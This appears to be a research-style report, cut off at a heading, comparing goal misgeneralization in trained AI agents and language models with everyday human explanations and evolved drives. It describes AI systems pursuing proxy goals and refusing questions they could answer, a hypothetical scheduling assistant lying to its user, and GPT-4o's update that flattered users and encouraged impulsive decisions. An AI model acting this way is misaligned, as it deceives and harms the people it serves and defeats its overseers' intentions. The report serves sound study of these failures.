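# Goal misgeneralization and everyday human self-description: habits, misplaced priorities, evolved drives and the limits of introspection

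## What goal misgeneralization is and what an everyday equivalent would need

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which a trained artificial intelligence (AI) system keeps its skills in situations unlike those in its training, but uses them to pursue a goal other than the one its designers intended. This happens even though the feedback in training correctly rewarded the intended goal. The system instead pursues a proxy goal, which earned the same feedback because the two goals coincided during training. The goals can diverge when there is a distribution shift, meaning a difference between the situations a system meets in training and those it meets afterwards.

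People also learn from reward and correction, and they have many everyday ways to admit that they went wrong. They can say that they misunderstood, gave in to a craving, acted out of habit, or lost sight of why they started. If none of these describes goal misgeneralization, a person who had learned a proxy might have no ready way to recognize it, and the same could be true of a language model that learned to talk about itself from human text. Whether any of them does depends on exactly what the failure consists of, which research on trained systems describes fairly precisely.

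### CoinRun

Later papers often use the example of a video game called CoinRun. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network to play it by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program acts, receives a numerical reward and gradually shifts towards the actions that led to more reward. The player (the "agent") starts at the left of a two-dimensional level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin gives a reward of 10, and nothing else in the game is rewarded. In the training levels the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, and reaching it ended the episode. Training ran for 200 million time steps over 100,000 generated levels, too many for a memorized sequence of moves to be much use.

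Then the researchers moved the coin to a random spot that the agent could still reach. The agent crossed the new levels as competently as before but generally ran past the coin to the far end. Training had rewarded it for getting the coin, but moving right had led to the coin in every training level, and Langosco and colleagues concluded that the agent had learned something like "move right".

It is hard to measure how completely the agent ignored the coin, because a player that cannot see the coin will still sometimes run into it. Langosco and colleagues worked out how often a player would hit an invisible coin. Their agent hit the coin more often than that, so training may have left it with a slight tendency to move towards coins. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment with another training algorithm and found almost no such tendency, because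 making the coin invisible left the agent's reward almost unchanged. A later follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), reports that a trained agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of levels, compared with 55.50 percent for a scripted player that cycled at random through three rightward moves.

Adding training levels that separate the two goals can make the failure rarer, but the share needed varies by game. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2 percent of the training levels, the failure became much rarer. Shah and colleagues found that spreading the coin over the rightmost fifth of the level in training was enough for the agent to find it anywhere. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, built three small maze games and varied the share of training levels that separated the goals from 0.001 percent to 10 percent.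 In one game, 1 percent was enough. In the other two, standard training kept producing agents that pursued the proxy until about 10 percent of levels separated the goals.

A theorem in the same paper explains this. Suppose rewards are scaled so that the best possible score on a level is at most 1, and a fraction $\alpha$ of the training levels separates the proxy from the intended goal. An agent that always pursues the proxy loses nothing on the remaining levels and at most 1 on each separating level, so its average loss is at most $\alpha$. In practice, training stops within some margin $\varepsilon$ of the best average score. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, an agent that pursues only the proxy meets that standard. A proxy can therefore survive training even when some levels separate it from the intended goal, provided those levels reduce the average score only slightly. This matters when looking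 for a human equivalent, because a human life will nearly always include a few occasions when a proxy and the real aim called for different actions.

The CoinRun agent was trained using an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward to expect and so steers what the actor learns. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates for 950 game images with and without a visible coin. The estimates rose sharply at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The actor went through it and kept moving right in all 114 cases, whereas an actor that matched the critic would have stopped at the wall, where the critic's estimate peaked. The trained system therefore contained two different proxies for the coin, closeness to the wall and movement to the right, so it may have no single goal to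 report.

### Two definitions

Langosco and colleagues count a case as goal misgeneralization when the system earns little reward in the new setting but still acts in a goal-directed way. They define "goal-directed" by comparing how well two kinds of description fit the system, a distinction they take from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018). The first description treats the system as a device and lists what it does in response to each input. The second treats it as an agent and names something that it optimizes.

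Take a trajectory $\tau$, the sequence of situations and moves that the system produced in the new setting. For each candidate reward function $R$, estimate how probable $\tau$ would be if the system were optimizing $R$, multiply by the prior weight $\eta_{\text{agt}}(R)$ of that candidate, and add up the results:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R)$$

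Do the same for every candidate device $d$, that is, every fixed mapping from observations to moves:

$$p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p_{\text{dev}}(\tau \mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d)$$

The system misgeneralizes its goal if its reward is low and, on average over its trajectories, $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$. One can then use Bayes' rule to find which reward functions best fit the behavior.

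Langosco and colleagues checked the definition on a 20-by-20 grid, using paths they generated by rule. One kind of path went reliably to the square where the goal used to be. Its negative log probability (lower means more probable) was 14.1 under the agent description and 30 under the device description, which gave it a 0.9999 probability of being an agent. Another kind wandered at random unless it came across a memorized route. It scored 72 as an agent and 69 as a device, and its probability of being an agent was 0.0674.

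The method distinguishes pursuing a goal from following fixed responses, as intended, though on easy cases. A lookup table that stored one move for every square could reproduce the walk to the old goal exactly, but so many such tables are possible that each gets a tiny prior weight. The difference between pursuing a goal and following a very large set of fixed responses is therefore partly a matter of which description is simpler. Langosco and colleagues concede that useful priors are hard to define and that the calculations quickly become intractable in complex environments. For CoinRun, they relied on watching what the agent did.

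Shah and colleagues wanted a definition that would apply to any learning system, and theirs needs no priors. A model is *capable* of a task in some setting if tuning it to do the task well there takes little training compared with learning the task from scratch. Its behavior is *consistent with a goal* of doing some task if, without any tuning, one can view the behavior as doing that task well. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in the new setting, the model has the capabilities that the intended goal requires, but its behavior is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one. The earlier definition did not include the capability requirement. If the CoinRun agent could not reach a coin in the middle of a level, Shah and colleagues would call that a failure of capability, whatever else the agent was doing.

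They state explicitly that a model can meet this definition without any internal representation of a goal or a "desire" to pursue one. An everyday equivalent would therefore need only a pattern in what someone does, not a secret wish or an unconscious motive. The person could truthfully say that they never wanted the thing they kept pursuing.

Both definitions descend from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", the practice of treating something as if it had beliefs and desires because doing so predicts its behavior. According to *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024), on this view whether a system is a goal-directed agent depends only on how well that description works, not on any observer-independent truth. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, use this to object to a related measure, which scores a mouse in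 a maze by how well the hypothesis "it is after the cheese" predicts its moves. If there is no cheese, every route is equally good for getting it, so the measure can't distinguish wandering from pursuit. Even when there is cheese, one still has to decide whether the mouse is after this piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively.

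The second half of that objection applies to CoinRun. "Move right" and "go to the wall" describe the same runs in ordinary levels, though the permeable wall did distinguish them, and Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that other objectives might fit as well. Such experiments can rule out candidate goals but may never leave just one. People face roughly the same limit when they infer a neighbor's goals. The objection limits how precisely we can name a proxy, but it is a much weaker argument against the judgment that the agent was not pursuing the coin.

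### Incompetence and wrongly specified rewards

A CoinRun agent that dies or gets stuck has also failed, but through incompetence. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) explain in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* why the distinction matters in practice. If a system plans with two learned models, one to predict outcomes and one to score them, improving the predictions should make it less clumsy. But if the scoring is wrong, better predictions make matters worse because the system pursues the wrong goal more skillfully.

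Another failure related to goal misgeneralization is a wrongly specified reward. Ngo and colleagues recount the case of a simulated claw that human raters were training to grab a ball. The claw learned to hover between the camera and the ball so that it seemed to be holding the ball, and the raters rewarded it by mistake. Langosco and colleagues distinguish the two failures by how the bad behavior scores on the reward function used in training. It scores well if the reward is wrongly specified but badly in goal misgeneralization, as when the CoinRun agent runs past the coin and earns no reward. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that the two can also occur together, when designers specify a goal imperfectly and the system then generalizes badly even from that.

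Applying this test requires knowing what the feedback rewarded. One can read this in a video game's code, but there is no such record for a person. If a man works every weekend, watching him work will not show whether his parents praised hard work only when it served some further purpose, in which case he may have learned a proxy, or praised hard work itself.

### Everyday explanations of behavior

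Philosophers and psychologists use the name folk psychology for the ordinary vocabulary of beliefs, desires, intentions, moods, habits and character with which people explain what they and others do. Böhm and Pfister (2015), in *How people explain their own and others' behavior*, tried to map part of it. They gave 50 psychology students 20 short descriptions, such as carrying an old lady's bag home, failing a driving test or telling a friend a lie, and asked for one brief explanation of each. Raters sorted the resulting 1,000 explanations into seven categories:

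- goals;
- lasting dispositions, such as traits, attitudes and skills;
- temporary states, such as emotions and bodily or mental states;
- intentional actions;
- outcomes of actions;
- events outside the person's control;
- attributes of the person or thing that the behavior concerns, such as the difficulty of an exam.

At least two of three raters agreed on a category for 91.3 percent of the explanations.

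Böhm and Pfister also propose rules for which category explains which. Goals explain actions, and higher goals or temporary states explain goals. For example, John calls a friend because he wants to invite him over, and he wants to invite him over because he is bored. The chain ends with dispositions, which nothing in the model explains. In a second experiment, 22 students had difficulty producing explanations that broke the rules. Given ten seconds each time, they produced an average of 0.64 explanations out of a possible three, compared with more than two when the rules allowed the link.

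Goal misgeneralization is largely a claim that a goal came from a history of feedback that fitted two goals equally well. The rules trace a goal to a further goal or a passing state, never to what someone was once rewarded for. This is suggestive but not strong evidence. People do say things like "I was brought up to finish my plate", so the gap may be in the scheme as much as in how people explain themselves. The 20 descriptions also included no one skillfully pursuing the wrong thing.

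The counts hold something else of interest. Böhm and Pfister describe actions as explained mainly by goals, and it is true that 28 of the 39 goal explanations they collected were for actions. Of the 184 classified explanations of actions, however, those 28 are a minority. Temporary states came up 60 times and dispositions 38 times. Point of view mattered as well. Half of the students read the descriptions in the first person and imagined themselves in the situation. They cited a disposition in 47 of 458 explanations, where students who read about somebody else did so in 99 of 455. For attributes of the thing or person at hand the figures ran the other way, 164 against 87. Students who explained "their own" behavior tended to look at what was in front of them and less at what they themselves were like, and a learned proxy is a fact about what one is like. (Imagining a situation is of course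 a weaker test than explaining something one has really done.)

Everyday language also has many words for doing the wrong thing on purpose. Böhm and Pfister's material includes lying and cheating on an exam as intentional actions. Whether these words apply depends on what the person knows or believes. A speaker lies only if she asserts something she takes to be false; if she believes it, she is mistaken. A student cheats if he breaks a rule he knows to be in force, even if he thinks it is a bad rule. If nobody told him that calculators were forbidden, using one is an error. Weakness of will, which philosophers define as acting against one's own judgment of what would be best, works the same way, except that the standard is the person's own judgment. Someone who pours a third drink because she sincerely thinks it is a good idea is therefore not weak-willed, though she may be foolish.

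None of this fits the CoinRun agent or a person in its position. Such a person would run to the wall in good faith and with considerable skill, without knowingly breaking a rule or acting against their own better judgment.

### Five features

The following checklist is original to this report. Items 1 to 4 restate conditions from the two definitions and the experiments behind them. Item 5 comes from the everyday words just described.

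1. Correct feedback shaped the behavior. In CoinRun the reward arrived when the agent reached the coin and at no other time.
2. The proxy and the intended goal agreed throughout training, or disagreed so seldom that pursuing the proxy cost almost nothing.
3. The skill survives the shift. The agent still clears the obstacles after the coin has moved.
4. The behavior is flexible pursuit of something, as opposed to a fixed response to a cue.
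5. The holder breaks no standard of its own, where a standard of its own includes any rule that it recognizes as binding on it.

Flexible pursuit is the hardest of these features to establish. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) describes how psychologists test for it. They change the outcome, for instance by moving the water in a maze, and see whether a rat stops running to the old place. If it stops, that is evidence of a goal, and if it keeps running, the behavior looks like habit. The CoinRun agent does poorly on this test, since it went to the old place after the coin had moved. One can reply that the test only shows that the *coin* was not governing the behavior. The agent may still be flexible about how it gets to the end of the level, and finding a way across unfamiliar terrain takes more than a reflex. But the 2023 follow-up also pictures an agent stuck jumping against the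 right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it, which is hard to describe as flexible. Feature 4 therefore comes in degrees, and since CoinRun, the standard example, has it only to a middling degree, a human candidate should not have to meet a stricter test.

Feature 5 is not part of either definition, so a case can count as goal misgeneralization without it. It is on the list because so much of the everyday vocabulary of wrongdoing depends on whether it is present. If a person who had learned a proxy were thereby breaking a standard they recognized, words such as "cheating" or "giving in" would already describe the case.

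The feature holds trivially for a small game-playing network, since it has no standards to break. It is less clear whether it holds for language models. Ngo and colleagues expect capable systems to acquire *situational awareness*, which includes knowing what behavior their human supervisors are looking for. Shah and colleagues imagine a scheduling assistant that learned, before the COVID-19 pandemic, to book Alice's meetings with friends in restaurants. When the pandemic comes, the assistant knows that she would now prefer video calls, but it still books restaurants and tells her something false about vaccination to persuade her. The assistant learned its proxy through innocent training, yet it knows it is going against Alice's wishes, and "lying" seems a good word for what it does.

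Such a system might not be breaking a standard *of its own*, since it could know exactly what somebody else wanted without accepting that as a rule for itself. Even the word "lying" is harder to apply to real models than the story suggests. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) contrasts them with animals, whose drives are fairly easy to guess (food, escape, fighting, mating), so an observer can infer an animal's beliefs from its behavior. With a language model, the observer is often unsure of both the goals and the beliefs, and several combinations of the two could explain the same behavior.

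## Experiments on trained systems and the everyday descriptions they invite

Researchers have produced goal misgeneralization in several settings besides CoinRun, and the results often resemble familiar human behavior. One agent seems to hoard, another seems overcautious, and a language model seems to be going through the motions. Each description carries assumptions that researchers can check against how the system learned and what it did. If one of these descriptions were correct, people would already have an everyday equivalent of goal misgeneralization.

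### Mazes and keys

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent, drawn as a mouse, to find cheese in computer-generated mazes that were different each time. In training, the cheese was always in the top right corner. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner. Because the mazes differed, the mouse can't have been repeating a route, as the phrase "force of habit" might suggest. Even when the researchers let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner during training, the agent still relied on location until that region was quite large.

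In another version, the reward was a yellow diagonal line at a random spot. The test mazes contained a red diagonal line and a yellow gem, so the agent had to choose between the old shape and the old color. It went for the gem 89 percent of the time in 102 trials, leaving out those in which the red line lay in its path. Rewarding an agent for reaching yellow lines fits "find yellow things" just as well as "find lines", so training did not settle which goal was intended. An onlooker might still say that the agent had misunderstood what it was supposed to fetch, but Langosco and colleagues call the outcome goal misgeneralization only on the assumption that the designers meant lines.

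One could simply say that the mouse likes yellow, and later work gives this kind of description some support. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 maze agents to reach objects of a particular color and shape. Some learned one goal and others learned two in succession. The researchers then had each agent choose between pairs of objects and used the choices to score every object. In 89.73 percent of pairs not used for scoring, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often, so the agents' preferences were fairly coherent. Shape generally mattered more than color, the reverse of the earlier result. Features of the first goal also kept some of their value after training on the second, and reversing the order of the two goals could change the final preferences considerably.

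"Taste" is a decent word for this pattern, but using it ends the inquiry too early, much as dispositions end the chain of explanation in Böhm and Pfister's scheme. Someone who says "I just like yellow" has no reason to suspect that the preference came from rewards for finding lines.

In the third experiment, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent made detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Sometimes it even spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys shown in its own inventory, in the corner of the screen.

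Most people would say the agent was hoarding keys, which captures the excess but not the cause. An agent mistakenly rewarded for collecting keys would behave the same way, so the word fits both a misgeneralized goal and a flawed reward. Hoarding also suggests a reluctance to part with things, whereas this agent used its keys to open chests. Collecting the surplus mainly wasted time, except when the agent got stuck on the inventory, which looks more like confusion about what was on the screen.

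### Shields and trees

Shah and colleagues built a game on a 14-by-14 grid with five monsters, five shields and five apples. The agent gained a point for each apple and lost one for each collision with a monster, unless it was carrying a shield, in which case both monster and shield disappeared. The best strategy is to collect shields while monsters remain and apples once they are gone. One agent trained only on 25-step episodes, when monsters were almost always present. In 200-step test episodes, the agents often destroyed all the monsters. The agent trained on 25 steps then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples, while those trained on 100 or 200 steps collected shields only about as often as an agent moving at random.

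"Overcautious" does not quite fit this agent. An overcautious person overestimates a danger or gives it too much weight, but this agent could see the whole grid and there were no monsters on it, so it had nothing to be cautious about. Its failure was also only partial, since it collected too many shields but did not give up apples altogether. Shah and colleagues describe a spectrum of goals that would all have done well in training, from "always prefer shields" to "prefer shields when there are monsters", and place this agent somewhere in the middle.

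The tree-chopping experiment had no separate test. An agent on a 10-by-10 grid earned a point for each tree it chopped, and it went on learning indefinitely. When $n$ of a possible ten trees were standing, the chance of a new one appearing was

$$r = \max\left(10^{-6},\; 0.3 \times \frac{\log(1+n)}{\log 11}\right)$$

The chance of regrowth is about 29 percent with nine trees, 9 percent with one tree and one in a million with none. At first the agent was too clumsy to deplete the forest, so chopping faster always earned more. Then it became good enough to clear nearly all the trees, and its reward fell almost to zero for a long time. Eventually it learned to leave the trees alone when there were six or fewer. In other runs, where a bare grid could not regrow, the agent wiped out the trees and never recovered.

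The agent's situation changed because it got better at chopping, not because someone moved a coin, as in CoinRun. Eventually "chop as fast as possible" and "chop sustainably" called for different actions. Human learning is closer to this than to CoinRun, because people have no fixed point at which training stops and testing begins.

"Short-sighted" describes the agent better than "greedy", because greed usually means taking more than one knows to be one's share. But "short-sighted" still suggests that the agent could have looked ahead and didn't, when it had had little experience of sparse forests. The everyday phrase "learned the hard way" fits its recovery more closely. The agent could recover only because its training continued and the loss of reward kept adjusting the network, which does not happen when researchers test a finished one.

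### Misunderstanding and the agent that followed a bad guide

Misunderstanding looks like the most promising of the ordinary descriptions. People say that a pupil "learned the wrong lesson" when she draws a mistaken conclusion from good examples, without meaning that she was lazy or dishonest. A person who misunderstood has a false belief about what somebody wanted, and normally corrects it when told. We can look for the same kind of correction in a trained system.

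The best test case is an agent that Shah and colleagues did not design to fail. Another team had trained it to visit colored spheres in a three-dimensional world, in an order that changed from episode to episode. It received a reward for each correct sphere and a penalty for each wrong one. During training, an expert bot that knew the order sometimes accompanied the agent and might leave partway through. The agent learned to follow the bot and to remember the order after the bot left.

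Shah and colleagues then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always went to a wrong sphere. The agent still followed it, steering competently around the obstacles but collecting repeated penalties, and scored far worse than an agent moving at random. By contrast, when the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it became incompetent, getting stuck near the edge of the map and doing nothing coherent.

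"Blind imitation" is an apt description except for the word "blind", because the agent's input included the rewards and penalties it had received. A person on a treasure hunt who heard a buzzer at every station would soon start to doubt the guide. According to Shah and colleagues, the equivalent for the agent would have been to follow the anti-expert to the first two spheres, register the penalty, and then explore alone, but it kept following the anti-expert.

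One objection is that nobody had really told the agent anything. The penalty appeared in its input as a number, and it would have had to learn what that number implied about its guide. It had little chance to do so, because the guide in training always went the right way and following it would hardly ever have led to a penalty. On this view, the agent is like someone who hears a correction in a language they don't speak. I think this is a fair defense of the agent, but it weakens the case for calling the mistake a misunderstanding, since information can correct a misunderstanding. The proposed remedy here was instead more training with a wider variety of partners, so that an agent would learn whom to imitate.

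The same paper includes a case where the instructions were in plain English. The researchers gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples of a computer evaluating expressions like $j + o - 6$. Each example had exactly two unknowns, and the computer prompted the user for both values before answering. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly. But given $6 + 2$, with no unknowns, it output the question "What's 6?" After the user replied that it was 6, Gopher gave the right answer, 8.

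This looks like going through the motions, although there is no evidence that Gopher knew the point of the routine or had stopped caring about it, as that phrase implies. The case is interesting because the examples influenced Gopher more than the prompt's description of a computer that could evaluate expressions with "zero or more unknown variables" and would give the answer once it had all the values. The transcripts are not a good test of how Gopher responds to correction, because the user supplied the number and never pointed out that the question was silly. The "training" also consisted of ten examples in a prompt, with no reward and no change to the network.

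Misunderstanding fits much better in a toy example from the appendix to the same paper. A program learns to book flights by watching a traveler called Alice choose. It assumes that she scores each flight by adding up its cost, its number of stops and whether it flies at night, each multiplied by a weight, and it searches for weights that reproduce her choices. Alice dislikes all three features, and stops most of all. Her true weights are $-1$ for cost, $-5$ for stops and $-3$ for night. On one occasion she has these options:

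| Flight | Score with Alice's weights $(-1, -5, -3)$ | Score with the learned weights $(1, -5, 2)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Cost 7, no stops, night | −10 | 9 |
| Cost 4, one stop, night | −12 | 1 |
| Cost 8, one stop, day | −13 | 3 |

Both sets of weights give the first flight the highest score. Alice took it to avoid a stop, but the program's weights imply that she enjoys spending money and flying at night. Later the program books her the worst flight available, an expensive one at night.

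Something very like a false belief about Alice's wishes caused this failure. The program acts on an estimate of what she wants, so if she says that she hates night flights, someone can change one number and the rest of the program will still work. Nothing in the anti-expert experiment shows a separate estimate of that kind. The imaginary scheduling assistant described earlier has a correct estimate of what its user wants but does not act on it. Goal misgeneralization therefore covers systems with a wrong estimate of what people want, systems with a correct one, and systems that may have none.

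### Language models that learned when to answer

Game-playing networks can't be told much, so it would be useful to have a language model in which training has separated skill from behavior. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) deliberately built one in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. They put the label "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B" in front of each of 375 multiple-choice science questions and wrote replies for two characters. Alice answered correctly under label A and refused under label B, and Bob did the reverse. After training on both sets of replies, a small language model introduced itself as Alice about half the time and as Bob otherwise.

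The model then underwent reinforcement learning on questions labeled A only, which rewarded correct answers but not the use of either name. After this training, the model answered as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy on A rose from 40 to 63 percent, close to the original model's 65.1 percent. Its accuracy on B fell from 40 percent to zero, although the questions were identical apart from the label. Training on B instead reversed these results.

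The mathematics behind this is short. Treat the model as a mixture of fixed policies, where policy $i$ has weight $w_i = e^{\eta_i}/\sum_j e^{\eta_j}$ and earns an average reward $r_i$ on the training questions. The whole mixture then earns $\bar{R} = \sum_i w_i r_i$. Training that follows the gradient of $\bar{R}$ changes each $\eta_i$ at the rate

$$\dot{\eta}_i = w_i\,(r_i - \bar{R})$$

This raises $\eta_i$ for policies that beat the average and lowers it for the rest. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that every policy except the best loses all its weight in the long run. The equation doesn't include how a policy behaves on questions outside the training set, so a policy that refuses all of them can win as easily as one that answers them.

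In a further experiment, on correction, the researchers labeled questions by year, from 2024 to 2027, and created policies that answered questions up to a cutoff year and refused later ones. At first the model mostly behaved as if its cutoff were 2024. Training on 2025 questions moved the cutoff to 2025 in 81 percent of cases, and training on 2026 questions then moved it to 2026 in 96 percent. Accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero throughout. A person who had misunderstood which questions to answer would surely have realized after the second correction that they should answer the 2027 questions too.

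That result is less surprising than it sounds, because none of the policies ever answered 2027 questions, so training had no such policy to select. The setup is artificial, since the researchers wrote the refusals themselves, made the labels explicit and had the model announce which character it was using. They say they don't expect natural failures to look much like this, and they offer the models as proof that such failures are possible. The basic effect persisted through several changes, including a model with 27 billion parameters, two different sets of questions in place of labels, and characters that differed in the language they reasoned in, but combining these changes proved difficult.

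This is also a doubtful case of goal misgeneralization. The feedback in the second stage was correct, but the refusals came from the first stage, which taught them directly. Refusing whenever a certain label appears is closer to a fixed response than to pursuing a goal. An onlooker might say that the model was "playing dumb", meaning that it was hiding what it could do, but Barzdukas and colleagues point out that their explanation requires no planning or intention.

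*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a case with a simpler setup, in which a language model learned to favor an answer's position because the correct answer had always been in the same place. The model's reports about itself come up later.

### The GPT-4o update

All of these examples are demonstrations. In *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking*, Hadshar (2023) collected the published examples of goal misgeneralization and found none in a deployed system. She also noted that a wrong goal and a missing skill can be hard to tell apart in practice. For example, one image classifier tended to label skin lesions malignant if there was a ruler in the picture. It could be described as competent at detecting rulers or simply as bad at detecting cancer.

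In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Many people would describe this as a change of goal. The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

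OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models with several reward signals, and that this update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes favor agreeable replies, and OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch evaluation that measured sycophancy and decided to release the update.

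On this account, the reward was flawed. The first section's test was whether the bad behavior scores well on the training reward, and flattery apparently did. The favorable user trials also suggest a flawed reward, because the flattery pleased new users too.

The same events could also be read as goal misgeneralization. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. If most of the replies users approved of in training really were helpful, a model could have learned to seek approval because it usually coincided with helpfulness. It could then have gone wrong with an angry or deluded user whom it could please only by making matters worse. OpenAI left some room for this reading in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, where it admitted focusing too much on short-term feedback and not allowing for how people's use of ChatGPT changes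 over time.

Deciding between the two readings requires knowing how the combined reward scored flattering replies in the conversations where flattery did harm, and neither account gives those scores. The answer also depends on what counts as the intended goal. If the goal was whatever the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings rewarded, the model may have learned it well. If it was what OpenAI wanted, the ratings were only a stand-in, and the company had introduced a gap between the two before the model learned anything.

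Shah and colleagues had the same difficulty with InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model that gave detailed advice on how to steal from a grocery store. They thought it might have learned to be informative from harmless questions and then answered harmful ones the same way. But during training, OpenAI had told the people rating its answers to put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness, so the ratings might have favored the advice. Even one of the model's developers could only guess that the ratings on such questions were inconsistent. On the published evidence, I think GPT-4o's behavior came mainly from a flawed reward, possibly with some misgeneralization as well.

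Ordinary language describes this case better than most of the others. OpenAI called the replies "disingenuous", which implies that the model did not mean what it said, and nobody had shown that. "People-pleaser" fits better because it describes someone who seeks approval when they should seek other people's good, usually without any bad intention, and people apply it to themselves. Everyday language can therefore name a particular proxy. But this term covers only approval, and it applies whether people learned to please because others rewarded flattery or because others rewarded kindness that happened to please.

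### How well misunderstanding fits

Against the five features, misunderstanding does well:

| Feature | Does misunderstanding have it? |
|---|---|
| Correct feedback shaped the behavior | Sometimes. "Learning the wrong lesson" fits, but many misunderstandings start with an unclear or misheard instruction. |
| The proxy and the intended goal agreed in training | Yes, when the mistake comes from examples. A wrong reading survives while it fits them. |
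| The skill survives the shift | Yes. One can do the wrong job very well. |
| The behavior is flexible pursuit | Yes. The person adapts the means to what they think is wanted. |
| The holder breaks no standard of their own | Yes. They are acting in good faith. |

It does so well partly because the checklist has no item about what the holder believes. Goal misgeneralization, unlike misunderstanding, does not require a false belief about what was wanted. The difference shows when someone points out the mistake. Take two new employees who both treat fast replies to email as the goal of their job, because their manager praised fast replies when every message was urgent. The manager now explains that careful answers were what mattered. One of them says "Oh, I misunderstood" and slows down. The other agrees completely, could explain the point to a colleague, and still works to empty the inbox.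 "I misunderstood" would be a poor description of the second employee's behavior now, even if it was true the week before.

People can say that they misunderstood, or that they may be misunderstanding, but hardly anyone can sincerely say "I believe you want fast replies, and I am wrong about that". They have to give up the false belief before they can report it as false. The term "misunderstanding" therefore describes certain learned proxies well once somebody else has exposed them, but it is little help in noticing a proxy that is still guiding behavior.

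## Evolved drives as the proposed human case

Writers on AI have often used evolved drives as their main human example of training that produced the wrong goal. In their comparison, natural selection is the training process, leaving descendants is the intended goal, and appetites for sweetness, fat, sex and status are the proxies produced instead. A misunderstanding normally ends when somebody explains the mistake, but someone who knows exactly what a second bowl of ice cream will do to their teeth can still want it. A craving therefore looks more like a proxy that keeps guiding behavior after the person knows better.

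### The premises of the comparison

The comparison has three premises. Genes spread when their carriers leave more offspring, or help relatives with the same genes leave more (biologists call the combined measure inclusive fitness). In the environments where humans evolved, certain experiences were correlated with fitness; for example, sweet food supplied energy and sex led to children. In modern environments, people can have sweetness without nourishment and sex without children.

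Biologists call this kind of situation evolutionary mismatch. *Evolutionary Mismatch and How To Evaluate It* (Lloyd, Rao and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a state in which an organism that evolved in one environment develops, in another, a trait that harms its fitness or well-being. Anyone who claims a mismatch therefore has to specify the ancestral environment, the new environment and the trait.

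The evidence is much better for some traits than for others. Sweetness is a fairly easy case because it indicates sugar in wild plants, so a forager could judge the calories in a fruit with a quick taste before spending effort gathering more. Status is harder, because supporting the claim that high standing once brought more children and now brings followers on social media would require finding out what standing consisted of in early human groups. Scientific American's *Four Fallacies of Pop Evolutionary Psychology* objects that such descriptions are speculative, because the fossil record holds a few clues about early human life and almost none about social interactions.

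The definition also mentions two kinds of harm, and one can occur without the other. A couple who use contraception and are happy with one child may have lowered their fitness without harming their well-being. Whether anything has gone wrong for them depends on whether fitness was ever the goal.

### Executing adaptations

John Tooby, an anthropologist, and Leda Cosmides, a psychologist, gave the standard account of how selection can favor fitness without producing creatures that pursue it. In *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (1992), they describe organisms as executing adaptations rather than maximizing fitness. An adaptation is a trait that spread because it helped earlier generations reproduce. A creature that executes adaptations acts on its sweet tooth, fear of heights and sexual desires, rather than working out in every situation which action would leave the most descendants,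 as a fitness maximizer would.

The two creatures would behave much alike in the ancestral environment but differently today. For example, a man who maximized his fitness would now donate to every sperm bank that accepted him, but hardly any man feels an urge to do so.

An animal example shows how badly an adaptation can misfire. In *Beetles on the Bottle* (1983), the entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz reported that males of a large brown Australian jewel beetle were trying to mate with discarded beer bottles. The males fly around looking for females, which are bigger and stay on the ground. Gwynne and Rentz put four bottles in an open area, and two had attracted males within half an hour. The beetles stayed on until somebody removed them, and one male kept trying to mate while ants attacked him. The bottles were brown and had rows of small bumps near the base that reflected light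 much as a female's wing covers do.

Biologists call a case like this an evolutionary trap. Until people began throwing bottles out of cars, a male that approached large, shiny, brown, bumpy objects nearly always found a female. The beetle responded to the bottle just as it would have responded to a mate, and nothing suggests that it had a goal of reproducing that the bottle frustrated.

### Ice cream and bear fat

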